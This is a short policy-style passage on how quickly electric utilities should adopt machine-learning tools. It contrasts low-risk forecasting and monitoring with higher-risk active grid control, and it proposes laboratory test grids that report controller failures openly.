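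The case for moving faster is strongest for forecasting, planning and read-only monitoring, where the losses from delay recur every year, most mistakes do little harm, and a utility can switch the tool off. Demanding near-certainty before using such tools makes little sense when the existing forecasts and fault searches are also often wrong. When an outage lasts three hours longer because a crew without such a tool couldn't find the fault, caution has harmed customers, although no investigation will list it as the cause.

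The argument for caution seems stronger for active control. The possible losses are large and some are irreversible, nobody has a good estimate of their likelihood, and the existing controls mostly work. Letting the model act rather than recommend may also add little benefit. If an operator accepts a good recommendation within five minutes, automation saves only those five minutes. Stewart and colleagues, who broadly favour adoption, warn that early adopters will suffer the effects of poor implementations, which on a grid could include reduced safety.

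There will be exceptions. A learned controller might prevent more blackouts than it causes where events are too fast for people and conventional automation does badly. That would be very valuable, but it would have to be demonstrated first, and no utility has much reason to run the test on its own customers.

In the example, waiting is worthwhile only because somebody else tries the tool first. If every utility waits, they all lose the savings and learn nothing. Publicly funded tests could provide the missing evidence, since a national laboratory can let a controller fail on a test grid without cutting off anyone's power. For that to help, the laboratories would have to publish the failures as well as the successes, including how many hours each controller ran and how often a safety limit overrode it.
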